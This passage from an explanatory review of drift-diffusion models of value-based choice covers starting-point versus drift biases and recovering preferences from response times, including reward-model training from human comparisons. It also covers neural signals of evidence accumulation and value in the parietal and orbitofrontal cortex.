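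The model fits were consistent with this, though not completely. The fit improved by 172 points on a measure similar to the DIC when the neighbours could shift the starting point, and by 76 when they could shift the drift rate. Across the group, the starting point moved towards the better set. When Izakson and colleagues looked at each person separately, this shift was clear in 10 of the 24. The direction of the effect on drift varied from person to person.

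In a second experiment, people priced a single highlighted product by moving a slider. They offered more when its neighbours had been valuable, again mainly when they answered quickly. Izakson and colleagues conclude that the head start isn't just preparation to press a particular key. This is reasonable, but people could still have prepared to move the slider towards high or low prices.

The four-second preview also complicates the term "pre-valuation bias". The highlighted products were among the six that people had been looking at, so they had probably begun to evaluate them before the choice started. The fitted starting point reflects everything that happened before the highlight appeared, including some evaluation of the two options. In the gambling experiments, people knew nothing about a gamble before it appeared, so the same parameter can represent a predisposition that doesn't depend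 on the options at all.

### Watching the hand

A common criticism of all these results is that researchers can't observe a starting point, so they infer it from choices and response times using a model that might be wrong. *Mouse-Tracking Substantiates the Contributions of Predispositions and Evaluations in Value-Based Choice* answers this criticism with a separate measurement. In several experiments, people chose by moving a mouse, so the researchers could record which way the hand went before the decision was complete.

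The angle of the first movement was related to the person's fitted starting point, and the whole path was related to the drift rate. When the researchers made one answer correct more often, both the predispositions and the initial angles changed. The speed of errors also depended on the predisposition, as expected if errors in the favoured direction have less distance to cover. Adding the mouse measurements to the drift-diffusion model improved its fit.

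This evidence is valuable because the standard model estimates the starting point without using the mouse path. If the fitted starting point were only a mathematical convenience, we would have little reason to expect it to predict which way the hand moves. But the angle of the path doesn't show why a person leans one way. She might expect that option to be better, prefer it out of habit, or have prepared a movement without forming any view of the options.

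### Biases that last through slow decisions

Not every bias that exists before a decision acts through the starting point. People often tend to repeat or avoid their previous response, even when successive trials are unrelated. Researchers had long assumed this happened because the decision variable did not fully return to neutral after each choice, so the next decision started closer to one response.

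Urai and colleagues tested this with data from six experiments on the perception of moving dots, visual contrast and faint sounds. They fitted models in which the previous response could change the starting point, the drift rate or both. The model with both changes fitted best in five of the six data sets, but only the drift bias explained why some people repeated their responses and others alternated. People with a stronger drift bias towards their last response repeated it more often.

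The response times led to the same conclusion. Earlier choices influenced even the slowest responses, whereas the effect of a biased starting point would have faded by then. This influence appeared after both errors and correct answers, and in experiments without feedback, so people were not simply repeating whatever had been rewarded. In most of the data sets, the best model included the previous two to four choices.

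Unexpectedly, people's starting point was, on average, slightly further from the response they had just made, and their fastest responses tended to alternate. Urai and colleagues suggest that this may reflect how the brain's movement areas recover after a key press. If so, the previous choice pushes people away from repeating it at the start of a decision and, in people who tend to repeat, towards repeating it later in the decision.

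These findings come from perception, but the same distinction applies to choices between snacks. If choosing a chocolate bar raises its value for the next trial, the effect should appear in the drift rate and favor the chocolate on whichever side of the screen it appears. A tendency to press the left key again would favor whichever snack is on the left. Changing the snacks' positions between trials can separate the two effects.

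Deliberate changes in bias can also act through drift. In *Humans strategically shift decision bias by flexibly adjusting sensory evidence accumulation*, people detecting targets were more willing to report one in some conditions than in others. A model in which the drift bias changed between conditions fitted better than one in which the starting point changed. The starting point was nearer the "no target" threshold in all conditions, so people apparently kept a cautious start but changed how readily they treated what they saw as evidence of a target.

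People's wishes may affect both parameters. Gesiarz, Cahill and Sharot (2019), in *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation*, asked 84 people to watch telephones and televisions pass on a conveyor belt and judge which kind of factory they were in. Each person had "invested" in one kind, and gained points for being there and lost points for being in the other, regardless of their answer. People still misjudged where they were on 31% of trials in the undesirable factory, compared with 25% of trials in the desirable one.

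The best model had a starting point 2.4% of the way to the desirable answer and a drift bias in the same direction. More evidence would soon have outweighed the small starting bias, but not the drift bias.

### When the drift grows during a decision

So far, separating the two biases has required assuming that the drift rate stays constant within a trial. If it changes, a drift bias can look like a starting-point bias.

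Suppose a reward for answering "left" adds 0.5 to the drift rate towards "left" throughout the decision, but the picture supports "right". The brain needs time to extract information from the picture, so the drift rate towards "right" starts at zero and rises by 2 each second. After t seconds, the reward has added 0.5t to the total for "left" and the picture has added t² to the total for "right". The total for "left" is larger until half a second has passed, when the total for "right" overtakes it. Fast responses therefore favour the rewarded side and slower ones favour the correct side, even though the starting point was neutral and the drift bias never changed.

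In ordinary perceptual tasks, a shift in starting point usually describes the effect of unequal rewards better than a drift bias does. *Multiphasic value biases in fast-paced decisions* (Corbett, Martinez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) reviews evidence that, under strong time pressure, models with constant drift fail to reproduce the change from early responses driven by reward to later ones driven by the picture. One successful alternative combines a constant drift bias with evidence that grows during the trial. In another, the reward drives the drift in a first stage and the picture drives it in a second.

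In Corbett and colleagues' own experiment, 17 people judged the direction of moving dots under tight deadlines, knowing that one direction was worth 30 points and the other 10. The best model included both a brief push towards the more valuable answer when the dots appeared and evidence that grew over time. From recordings of the brain's preparation for movement, the team also concluded that people began preparing the more valuable response earlier, but that preparation for the other response rose more steeply before the dots appeared. A single starting point and a single drift bias can't describe opposing biases like these within one trial.

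This alternative is more plausible for some of the earlier results than for others. Izakson and colleagues gave people 1.5 seconds to choose, so information about the highlighted products may still have been building up when many people responded. People in the gambling experiments had no such deadline and took more than a second on average. But they had to read two numbers before comparing them, so evidence about the gamble may have been weak at first. If so, a constant dislike of gambling would have influenced the fastest responses most. Zhao and colleagues did not include growing drift in their model comparison.

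### Why the two estimates trade off

Even when the drift is constant, it can be hard to estimate both biases from the same data. Suppose our chooser values two snacks equally, with b and σ both at 1. A head start of 0.1 towards the chocolate bar and a drift bias of 0.1 per second towards the orange almost exactly cancel, so she chooses each snack about half the time. The biases show only in her response times, which average about 0.93 seconds for the chocolate bar and 1.06 for the orange.

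This difference of 0.13 seconds is small compared with the standard deviation of her decision times, which is about 0.8 seconds. With 100 choices, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.16 seconds, which is larger than the difference. With 1,000 choices, it would fall to 0.05 seconds. Fitting the whole distribution of response times works better than comparing the two means, but so small a difference is still hard to detect with few choices.

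A fit that puts the head start 0.1 too high can therefore match the choices by putting the drift bias about 0.1 too low. Across many people, such errors make the two estimates correlate negatively even if nobody has either bias. *A causal role for the right frontal eye fields in value comparison* reports a likely case. One group had a fitted starting point further to the left and a drift bias further to the right than the comparison group, but chose the left option no more or less often. The paper suggests that this was probably due to the trade-off.

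Fitting the wrong model can also make the estimates of starting point and drift bias move in opposite directions, even when there is only one source of bias. Urai and colleagues found this when they simulated decisions with a drift bias that grew nonlinearly and fitted them with a standard model. In their real data, the two estimates correlated negatively, at −0.29 on average, but the correlation was too weak for them to draw a conclusion.

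A starting-point bias and a drift bias can explain much of the same data, and model comparison scores can hide this overlap. In the factory experiment, adding only a drift bias improved the DIC by 174 points, and adding only a starting-point bias improved it by 161. Adding both improved it by 236, far less than the sum of the separate improvements. A researcher who tested either bias alone would find strong support for it. Many earlier studies of choice repetition tested only the starting point, which helps explain why the drift bias went unnoticed.

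### Designs that reduce the problem

The most useful step is to change people's expectations while keeping some of the options the same. Zhao and colleagues did this with their shared gambles, which let them see the starting point and the drift move in opposite directions. Their estimates of the starting point from the shared gambles alone correlated with those from all the gambles at 0.86 and 0.76 in the two groups, as expected if the starting point doesn't depend on the gamble a person is about to see.

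The experiment should also include many pairs in which the favoured response selects the less valuable option, because a biased starting point produces fast errors in these trials and a drift bias does not.

Another test is to change how careful people are, since a higher threshold weakens the effect of a head start on choices and strengthens that of a drift bias. Izakson and colleagues did not manipulate caution, but they found that people who responded more slowly on average showed smaller effects of the unavailable products. This fits a head start, although slow and fast people may differ in other ways. It would be more convincing to tell the same people to be quick in some blocks and careful in others. The careful blocks would also produce more slow responses, which a tight deadline removes and where the two biases differ most.

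Researchers can test the fitting method by simulating choices with known starting points and drift biases, using as many trials as the real experiment, and checking whether the method recovers those values. Zhao and colleagues ran such a test and found that the method recovered their model's parameters adequately. But this test assumes that the model is right, so researchers should also simulate choices from alternative models, such as one with growing drift. If fitting the standard model to these choices yields a starting-point bias when the simulation had none, then finding such a bias in real choices is weak evidence that it exists.

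Measuring the predisposition separately helps with both the trade-off between the two bias estimates and the choice of model. In a mouse-tracking experiment, the first movement can narrow the range of plausible starting points, which limits how far an error in one estimate can offset an error in the other. The measurement has to come early because the direction of the hand also reflects the drift once evaluation has begun.

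## Recovering values from choices and response times

An online shop can see which snack a customer buys and how long she takes to choose, but not how much more she wants it than the alternative. To estimate that difference, the shop has to use the model in reverse, inferring values from choices and response times.

This is easy if the starting point is neutral, because the formulas for the choice probability P and the mean decision time then combine into one:

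v/b = (2P − 1) / mean decision time

To estimate the drift rate, the analyst subtracts the number of orange choices from the number of chocolate choices and divides by the total decision time. With a drift rate of 0.5, and with b and σ both at 1, a customer making 100 choices picks chocolate about 73 times and spends a total of 92 seconds deciding. The estimate is (73 − 27)/92, or 0.5, which matches the drift rate.

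The formula gives only the ratio v/b, so a hasty person with a low threshold appears to have strong preferences. To correct for this, the analyst also needs the product vb, which the person's choices determine.

Response times help most in recovering values when choices are nearly unanimous. A decision-maker chooses the better option on 98.2% of trials at a drift rate of 2 and on 99.8% at a drift rate of 3. An analyst would need about 330 choices from each pair of options for that difference to reach two standard errors. About 25 choices from each pair are enough to separate the mean decision times, which are 0.48 and 0.33 seconds, if the threshold is the same for both pairs.

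### Two errors in the simple formula

An analyst who applies the simple formula to someone with a starting point of x0 gets

v/b + x0 / (b × mean decision time)

The second term is error. If the true drift rate is 0.5 towards chocolate and the customer also has a head start of 0.3 towards it, the formula gives 0.89. If she has the same head start but values the snacks equally, the true drift rate is 0 and the formula gives 0.33.

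Ignoring non-decision time causes a different error. The table shows both errors, with b and σ set to 1. In the last column, the starting point is neutral, but the analyst counts 0.4 seconds of non-decision time as decision time.

| True drift rate | Estimate if the analyst ignores a head start of 0.3 | Estimate if the analyst ignores 0.4 s of non-decision time |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.18 | −0.35 |
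| 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 1.51 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 2.87 | 1.09 |

Non-decision time shrinks every estimate but never changes which option has the higher estimated value. It shrinks estimates of strong preferences most, so a drift rate four times as large looks only about three times as large. An analyst could easily mistake this for diminishing sensitivity to value.

A head start towards one option can lead the analyst to infer the wrong preference. If the true drift rate is 0.2 towards the chocolate and the head start is 0.3 towards the orange, the estimated drift rate is −0.12, and the analyst concludes that the chooser prefers the orange.

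Adding response times in this way does not correct for a head start. Estimates from choices alone, using the logistic rule, would be 0.83 instead of 0.89 in the first example and 0.31 instead of 0.33 for the equally valued snacks. Chocolate choices are faster than orange ones, which would reveal the bias, but the formula loses this difference by averaging the times of both choices. A full fit of the model with x0 as a free parameter uses it.

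*A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* includes a proof that the formula still holds when the starting point varies randomly around an average of zero. A starting bias towards the left side of the screen therefore cancels out if each snack appears equally often on each side. Swapping sides doesn't remove a bias towards chocolate, because that bias follows the chocolate.

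### What noisy choices cannot reveal

The formula assumes a diffusion process. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, asked what an analyst can infer with much weaker assumptions. In their model, each option has a fixed average value, but the difference a person feels between two options varies between occasions, and she chooses the one she values more at that moment. They start from the known result that an analyst can't tell from choice frequencies which option has the higher average value without assuming something about the shape of this noise.

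A person can usually choose one option and still value the other more on average. In their example, a person whose attitude to risk fluctuates chooses between a sure payment of 1 and a lottery with a one-in-twenty chance of paying 20. She takes the sure payment 60% of the time, but she only ever prefers it by a modest margin, whereas she sometimes prefers the lottery by a large one. On average, the lottery is worth slightly more to her. An analyst who assumed symmetric noise would wrongly conclude that she values the sure payment more.

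Response times help if the analyst assumes that a larger felt difference, in either direction, produces a faster choice. Under that assumption, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that a person values A at least as much as B if

P × FA(t) ≥ (1 − P) × FB(t) for every time t

Here FA(t) is the share of her A choices that she makes within t seconds, and FB(t) is the same for B. In words, by any time t she has chosen A at least as often as B.

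The proof works because the choices she makes within t seconds are exactly those with a margin above some level. If A leads at every deadline, then margins above any given level favour A at least as often as B. The average difference must then favour A too.

In the lottery example, the condition fails for the sure payment because the fastest choices all go to the lottery. It also fails for the lottery because, across all choices, the sure payment is chosen more often, by 60 to 40. The analyst can therefore draw no conclusion, but avoids drawing the wrong one. In general, the method can either confirm that a person prefers the option she chooses more often or leave the question open, but it can't show that she prefers the option she chooses less often.

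A constant non-decision time doesn't cause a problem here, because it delays both choices equally. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also show that the condition always holds for the better option if the data come from a diffusion process that starts at zero and has constant or falling thresholds. But with a head start of 0.3 towards chocolate and two equally valued snacks, chocolate leads at every deadline, and the analyst infers a preference that doesn't exist. In the earlier case of a drift rate of 0.2 towards chocolate and a head start towards the orange, the orange leads at every deadline. The key assumption fails because her speed depends on the head start as well as on how strongly she feels.

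If the analyst assumes symmetric noise, response times can also rank options that the person has never compared. Suppose she chooses chocolate over crackers 80% of the time and an orange over crackers 75% of the time. To apply the theorem, the analyst finds the response time at the percentile (1 − P)/P for each choice, where P is how often she makes it. This is the 25th percentile for her chocolate choices and the 33rd for her orange choices. If the chocolate time is shorter, she prefers chocolate to the orange. Comparing the average times instead would not be valid.

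### Preferences from response times alone

These results are theorems, but real response times also depend on tiredness, reading speed and much else. In *Revealed strength of preference*, Konovalov and Krajbich (2019) tested how much response times still reveal about people's preferences. They used human choices about gambles, sooner and later payments, and sharing money with a stranger. They estimated a preference for each person, such as how much more losses weigh than gains, from all of that person's choices, and then tried to recover it from response times.

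One test used a single question, whether to accept an even chance of winning $12 or losing $7.50. Of the 61 people asked, 44 refused. Those who refused faster tended to show more loss aversion across their full set of 30 choices, with a correlation of −0.43 between response time and loss aversion. Among the 17 who accepted, slower people tended to be more loss averse, with a correlation of 0.41, but with so few people this was not statistically significant.

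Konovalov and Krajbich then estimated preferences from response times alone. A diffusion model with the same threshold for everyone gave estimates that correlated with the choice-based ones at between 0.36 and 0.57. A cruder method based on each person's slowest decisions did better. Someone choosing between $25 today and $40 in 30 days is indifferent at one particular discount rate, and a very slow answer suggests that her own rate is close to it. The researchers therefore calculated this indifference rate for the slowest tenth of each person's decisions and averaged the results. They did the same for the other preferences.

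| Preference | Correlation with the choice-based estimate |
|---|---|
| Patience | 0.71 |
| Loss aversion | 0.64 |
| Dislike of having more than the other person | 0.56 |
| Dislike of having less than the other person | 0.44 |

These figures are impressive for a method that doesn't use people's choices, though even the best leaves about half of the variation between people unexplained. People were also more likely to reverse slow choices. When the same gamble came up twice, the choices they later reversed had taken a median of 2.36 seconds, compared with 1.40 seconds for those they repeated.

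Konovalov and Krajbich assumed a neutral starting point, and their benchmark can't test that assumption. With a head start of 0.3 towards one option, the mean decision time is longest when the drift rate is about 0.3 towards the other, which is also almost exactly where the person chooses each option half the time. A head start therefore shifts the choice-based and time-based estimates of indifference by nearly the same amount, so the two can agree closely even when both are wrong. This matters for gambles because Zhao and colleagues found that people lean towards refusing before they know the amounts. Some of the apparent loss aversion in both estimates may come from that bias.

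### Values that add up

If the drift rate depends only on value differences, the log-odds of choosing chocolate over an orange must equal the log-odds of choosing chocolate over crackers plus those of choosing crackers over an orange. Observed choices generally don't satisfy this exactly, because each pair is presented only a limited number of times. *Measuring utility with diffusion models* (Berlinghieri, Krajbich and colleagues, 2023) introduces an estimator that enforces this equality.

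Suppose the direct comparison of chocolate and orange gives log-odds of 1.0, while the route through crackers gives 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. With three snacks, the estimator counts the direct comparison twice and the indirect one once, which gives 0.9. With more snacks it averages over more routes. The result, L, is always consistent with a single set of values. Response times then set the threshold. With σ at 1, each pair provides an estimate of b² equal to

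mean decision time / [(2/L) tanh(L/2)]

The estimator averages these over all pairs, takes the square root to get b, and divides each L by 2b to get the drift rate.

They applied it to two existing experiments in which the researchers knew the true values. In one, 20 people learned how often each of six Japanese characters led to a reward, from 20% to 80% of the time, and then chose between all possible pairs. In the other, Shevlin and colleagues gave 70 people the task with coloured squares. The estimated values rose in nearly a straight line with the probability of reward. For the squares, they rose slightly more steeply at higher values, as Shevlin and colleagues had found.

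Measured against a straight line, which was assumed to be the correct answer, the new estimator's average error was smaller than logistic regression's for the squares but not for the characters. The estimator was no more accurate than HDDM, a widely used program that fits diffusion models to a whole group at once, but it ran in microseconds, while such fits can take hours or days.

However, the gain over logistic regression is little evidence of how useful response times are, because the estimator gets the relative values entirely from choices and uses the times only to set their scale. It also assumes an unbiased starting point, and the main analysis treats the whole response time as decision time. Berlinghieri and colleagues warn that the estimator may perform poorly when response biases or non-decision times are substantial.

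### Sooner or later

*A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* contains a more direct test of whether response times improve predictions. The method builds on the ratio v/b but doesn't require anyone to face the same pair twice. The analyst first writes v/b as a function g of the options' features, such as an amount of money and a delay. For each choice, with z equal to +1 for A and −1 for B and a decision time of t, the analyst calculates

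t × g²/2 − z × g

and then looks for the function g that makes the average of this quantity as small as possible. For a single pair, the minimum is at the average of z divided by the average of t, which is the simple formula again. For many different pairs, the same calculation combines them all.

One hundred people each made about 141 choices between a smaller amount immediately and $10 later. The model was fitted to each person's first 100 choices and used to predict the rest. The version with response times predicted 6.3% of choices wrongly, against 7.5% for the version with choices alone, a difference of about one mistake in every 80 predictions. A rival model, in which each option has its own running total and the first total to reach a threshold determines the choice, got 12.2% wrong. Almost 90% of people also looked more patient when the model included their response times.

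The paper also reports, as a sign of accuracy, that 95% of response times fell within one standard deviation of the predicted mean. That is too many for an accurate fit, because only about 82% of decision times fall in this range in a diffusion model with equally valued options. The real times therefore varied less than the fitted model implies. Ignoring non-decision time would have this effect, because non-decision time raises the mean without adding to the spread.

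The method works when starting points vary around zero, but not when they consistently favour one option. In this application the drift rate depends only on the amounts and the delay. Someone who leans towards immediate payment before reading either number would look impatient, whether or not the analysis includes her response times.

### Training AI systems on human comparisons

Developers of chatbots and image generators have the same inverse problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two outputs of an AI system, and the developers train a second model, called a reward model, to give the chosen output a higher score. They then train the system to produce outputs with high scores. The standard method uses the logistic choice rule with scores in place of values, and ignores response times. Since people usually see each pair only once, developers learn from a choice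 which output someone preferred, but hardly anything about how strongly.

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, start from the simple formula with the threshold fixed at 1, so that the difference in score is 2P − 1 divided by the mean decision time. The difficulty is that nobody can observe the mean time for a pair that appears once. A developer has to estimate it from other pairs, and any error goes straight into the scores. Their solution is to train the reward model to minimise the average of

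[Y − (T − t) × r̃ − r × t]²

Y is the choice (+1 or −1), T is the time it took, t is the estimated mean time for that pair, r̃ is a rough first estimate of the score difference, and r is the improved estimate.

The middle term makes errors in t nearly cancel. Suppose the true score difference is 0.5 and the true mean time is 0.92 seconds, but the developer estimates the mean time as 1.1 seconds. Dividing 0.46 by 1.1 gives 0.42. With a first estimate of 0.6 for the score difference, the new method gives 0.52, even though that estimate and the time estimate are each off by about a fifth.

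Sawarni and colleagues prove that, for simple reward models, the error of the choice-only method grows exponentially as preferences get stronger, while the error of their method grows far more slowly. Their method also beat the choice-only method in all their experiments, but none of these used human response times. Even for Pick-a-Pic, a collection of about 500,000 generated images, they treated an existing model's scores as the truth and simulated both choices and times using a diffusion process with an unbiased starting point and a known non-decision time. Their correction protects against errors in the estimated mean time, and small errors in non-decision time also matter little. It does not address starting-point bias, which makes the underlying formula itself wrong.

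Their method also assumes that everyone shares the same scores. Suppose half of the annotators have a drift rate of 2 towards answer A and the other half have a drift rate of 1 towards answer B. The average is 0.5 towards A, but the formula applied to the pooled data gives 0.16, because it weights each person's drift rate by their decision time, and people with weaker preferences take longer. Using choices alone gives a slightly worse estimate, 0.10, so response times neither cause this problem nor solve it.

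*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) relies on the much weaker assumption that faster choices reflect stronger preferences within a group of similar comparisons, such as those by one annotator. The method sorts each group by response time and trains the reward model to score the chosen answer higher in every comparison, with larger score differences for faster choices. It never compares a quick annotator's times with a slow one's and needs no formula linking times to scores.

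With simulated response times, including some from a diffusion model, ResponseRank matched the choice-only method while using 61–83% as much data. Real response times didn't help when Kaufmann and colleagues tested the method on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared chatbot answers. The method improved results by 3.0 percentage points on a separate benchmark for reward models, but only when it ranked comparisons by how many annotators had agreed instead of by response time. The researchers suggest that the times were uninformative because annotators also spent time rating and justifying their choices. Reading two long answers, unlike glancing at two snacks, may also have taken up most of the time.

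ResponseRank doesn't explicitly assume a neutral start, but a head start still distorts its ranking of preference strength. With b and σ at 1, an annotator who has no preference but a head start of 0.3 towards the first answer takes 0.77 seconds on average when she chooses it. An unbiased annotator with a strong preference (a drift rate of 1) takes 0.76 seconds on average, so ranking by speed treats the two choices as showing almost equally strong preferences.

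## Which brain signals carry value and accumulated evidence

A drift-diffusion model can fit a person's choices and response times even if their brain does something different. If the brain does accumulate evidence, researchers should be able to find two kinds of signal. An input signal follows the value the person is currently considering. An integrator signal follows the running total and keeps its level between samples. The integrator signal should also reach the same level just before every choice, however long the choice took, because the model ends a decision at a threshold.

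If four successive samples favour the chocolate bar over the orange by 3, −1, 2 and 4 units, the input takes those values in turn, while the integrator adds them up and reaches 3, 2, 4 and 8. The second sample favours the orange, but the integrator's total still favours the chocolate bar.

In an ordinary experiment, other signals can look like an integrator. If the orange becomes almost as attractive as the chocolate bar, evidence accumulates more slowly, but the choice also becomes harder, takes longer and leaves a more valuable option unchosen. Brain scanners make these signals harder to tell apart because they blur activity over several seconds. An integrator that takes twice as long to reach the same threshold produces about twice as much total activity, so it looks more active in hard choices. A region that detects difficulty, or one that stays active while the person is working on the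 task, also looks more active in hard choices.

### Moving dots and the parietal cortex

The search for where the brain accumulates evidence began with monkeys judging moving dots. Some of the dots move together to the left or right while the rest move at random, and the monkey reports the direction by looking at one of two targets. Researchers recorded from the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), part of the parietal cortex. Many LIP neurons fire before the monkey looks at a particular place, called the neuron's response field.

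A neuron's firing rate climbed as the monkey watched the dots if the monkey was going to choose the target in that neuron's response field. The review *Neural correlates and neural computations in posterior parietal cortex during perceptual decision-making* reports that the rate climbed faster when more dots moved together and reached a common level just before the eye movement. The slope behaves like a drift rate and the common level like a threshold.

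These results came from averages over many trials, which remove the noise that, in the model, makes the same dots lead to different choices. An average can also hide a different process. If a neuron jumps from 10 to 50 spikes per second at a random moment on each trial, its average rate climbs smoothly. Some studies have reported such jumps, and *Cortical circuit-based lossless neural integrator for perceptual decision-making* points out that a population can still ramp when its individual neurons jump.

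To see a single decision, researchers have to record from many neurons at once. This is difficult in LIP because neurons with the same response field do not lie next to each other, as *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates* explains. In *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024) used new high-density probes to record from 54 to 203 LIP neurons at a time in two monkeys. They combined the neurons' activity into one number at each moment, using several sets of weights. All gave similar results, including a plain average of the neurons whose response fields contained one of the targets.

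On single trials, this number wandered up and down instead of climbing smoothly, and the traces from different trials spread apart over time. In a diffusion process, the levels at an earlier time s and a later time t correlate at √(s/t), so the levels at 0.1 and 0.2 seconds should correlate at 0.71 and those at 0.2 and 0.3 seconds at 0.82. After allowing for smoothing and measurement noise, the team found a similar pattern. However, a single jump, equally likely at any moment within one second, would give correlations of 0.67 and 0.76, so the pattern is weaker evidence for diffusion than it seems.

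The link to behaviour is more convincing. Among trials with the same motion, a higher signal early in the decision made the monkey more likely to choose the corresponding target and to choose it sooner. The signal predicted both outcomes better as the decision went on. Once the team controlled for the signal's level at 0.55 seconds, earlier levels added much less to the prediction, as expected if the later level already contains the earlier evidence. So the population behaves much like the decision variable, whether or not its individual neurons jump.

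A plausible input to the target neurons is the 5% to 10% of recorded neurons that responded to the direction of the dots themselves. Their activity began to depend on that direction about 0.1 seconds before the target neurons' activity did, and it didn't build up or reach a common level before the eye movement.

The recordings differ from the simplest model in two ways. Activity reached the common level only before choices of the target that the recorded neurons represented, which suggests two competing totals instead of one. Activity also rose when the dots had no overall direction. Steinemann and colleagues interpret this rise as an urgency signal, which has the same effect as a falling threshold.

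None of this proves that LIP makes the decision. In these experiments, the monkey answers with its eyes, and *Sequential sensory and decision processing in posterior parietal cortex* argues that much of the ramp comes from preparing the eye movement. LIP could also receive evidence that another area has already accumulated, since neurons in the prefrontal cortex, the striatum and the superior colliculus ramp too. *Evidence accumulation occurs locally in the parietal cortex* argues that an area that only receives accumulated evidence should not show the processing stages that precede accumulation. The direction neurons that Steinemann and colleagues found are such a stage.

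*Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions* reviews experiments in which silencing LIP had no effect on judgements of dot motion but made monkeys less likely to choose targets on the affected side when they could choose freely. LIP may therefore be unnecessary for judging dot motion, even though it is the area with the best evidence for accumulation during that task, and may matter more for free choices.

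### How a circuit could add up evidence

A single neuron loses most of its activity within a fraction of a second of its input ending, so something has to keep the running total from fading. In one well-known design, two populations of neurons inhibit each other. Their activities, yA and yB, change as follows, leaving out the noise:

dyA/dt = IA − λyA − wyB

dyB/dt = IB − λyB − wyA

IA and IB are the inputs for the two options, λ (lambda) is the rate at which activity decays, and w is the strength of the inhibition. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the change in the difference D = yA − yB:

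dD/dt = (IA − IB) + (w − λ)D

If w equals λ, the last term disappears and D adds up the difference between the inputs. Adding noise gives the drift-diffusion equation, with D as the decision variable and IA − IB as the drift rate.

The balance between λ and w has to be quite exact. If λ is 10 per second and w is 9, D leaks, and evidence from one second ago counts for only 37% of its original weight. If w is 11, D grows on its own, and the same evidence counts for 2.7 times its original weight. The equations also fail once the losing population falls silent, because it can then no longer reduce its inhibition of the winning one. Brown, Cho and colleagues (2026) discuss both limits in *Neural circuit models for evidence accumulation through choice-selective sequences* and note that extra feedback could make such circuits less sensitive to their exact settings.

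Unlike D, the sum of the two activities settles quickly at (IA + IB)/(λ + w) and stays there. This could help to explain why choices between two good options are fast, since higher inputs lift both populations closer to their thresholds (though, like extra noise, this would make choices less accurate). But if a brain scanner measures both populations together, the accumulated evidence cancels out, because one rises as much as the other falls. The scanner can detect it only if the winner gains more than the loser loses. Failing to find an integrator in a brain scan is therefore weak evidence that the region doesn't contain one.

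An integrator doesn't need neurons that stay active throughout the decision. Brown and colleagues analysed 14,247 neurons in mice that ran down a virtual corridor, saw towers on both sides and earned a reward for turning towards the side with more. The neurons fired briefly, one after another, as the mouse advanced. In one of the team's models, two chains of neurons represent left and right. At each position, one neuron from each chain is active, and the difference between their firing rates represents the evidence so far. The pair then passes this difference to the next pair. In another model, the accumulated evidence determines which neurons are active instead of how strongly they fire.

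Recordings from the neocortex mostly fitted the first model, and those from the hippocampus the second. In both models, the mouse's position controls when activity passes to the next neurons in the sequence. Researchers have seen similar sequences in tasks without navigation, so human choices, such as picking a snack at a table, might also work this way. If they do, a search for single neurons that ramp up during the whole decision could miss the integrator.

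### Values in the orbitofrontal cortex

To choose between options by value, the brain needs a signal of how much the person wants each one. The leading candidate for the source of this signal is the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes. Studies in monkeys have identified three groups of neurons there: some track the value of one offer, some the value of the chosen option, and some the identity of the chosen option. Only the first group could provide input to the comparison, because the activity of the other two depends on the comparison's result.

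Battista, Padoa-Schioppa and Wang (2026), in *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, trained 20 simulated networks to choose between goods that varied in quantity and probability. All three groups appeared in every network without being built in. The connections from the inputs computed the values, and the connections within the network compared them through inhibition. When the team removed the internal connections, the network still carried information about value but could no longer choose. These results show that such a circuit can work, but they don't establish that the orbitofrontal cortex uses it. They also provide little evidence about response times, because the networks answered in a separate response phase.

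In *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, Barack (2025) reviews the evidence that the orbitofrontal cortex represents value. Neurons there respond to an odour that predicts juice, and respond less once the animal has drunk its fill of that juice. Electrically stimulating the area while a monkey views one option biases its choice towards the other. But animals with damage to this area can still learn which objects bring rewards, and they remember what they learned before the damage. However, they often lose the ability to stop choosing a food after eating their fill of it.

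Some researchers therefore think that the area maps the current situation, including which rule applies and what will follow from each action, with value as only one part of the map. Defenders of the value theory reply that the values used in choosing may be separate from those used in learning. Either way, a neuron whose activity seems to track value may instead be tracking another feature of the task that changes with value.

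### Comparing sweetness with sweetness

In the equations so far, the brain works out a value for each whole option and then compares the two values. Perkins and Rich (2025), in *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*, found little sign of this in the orbitofrontal cortex. Two monkeys chose between drinks that differed in sweetness and in the probability of delivery. A separate coloured bar showed each attribute, so the researchers could tell which attribute the monkey was looking at.

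The monkeys' mistakes suggest that they compared sweetness with sweetness and probability with probability. Taller bars meant "better" in some colours and "worse" in others. The monkeys made more mistakes when the two sweetness bars used opposite codes and the two probability bars did too, but not when the codes differed only between sweetness and probability.

Of the 322 neurons recorded, only about 10% at any time represented the combined value of the chosen drink, and almost none represented that of the unchosen one. Between 20% and 30% represented a single attribute. When the monkey looked at an attribute, neurons responded more strongly the better it was, and less strongly the better the same attribute was in the other drink. Perkins and Rich detected this comparison by taking gaze into account. An earlier analysis that ignored gaze had found no sign of it.

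This is compatible with a drift rate based on the value difference. Suppose drink A scores 4 for sweetness and 2 for probability, drink B scores 2 and 5, and the scores add up. Comparing whole drinks gives 6 − 7 = −1, and comparing attributes gives (4 − 2) + (2 − 5) = −1. The average evidence is the same if both attributes get equal attention. But when attributes are compared, the evidence favours A while the monkey considers sweetness and B while it considers probability, much as decision field theory proposes.

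An additive rule fit the monkeys' choices better than one that multiplied sweetness by probability, so the example is realistic for this task. However, showing the attributes as separate bars makes it easy to compare one at a time. A photograph of chocolate doesn't show its taste and healthiness in different places, and people may combine them differently.

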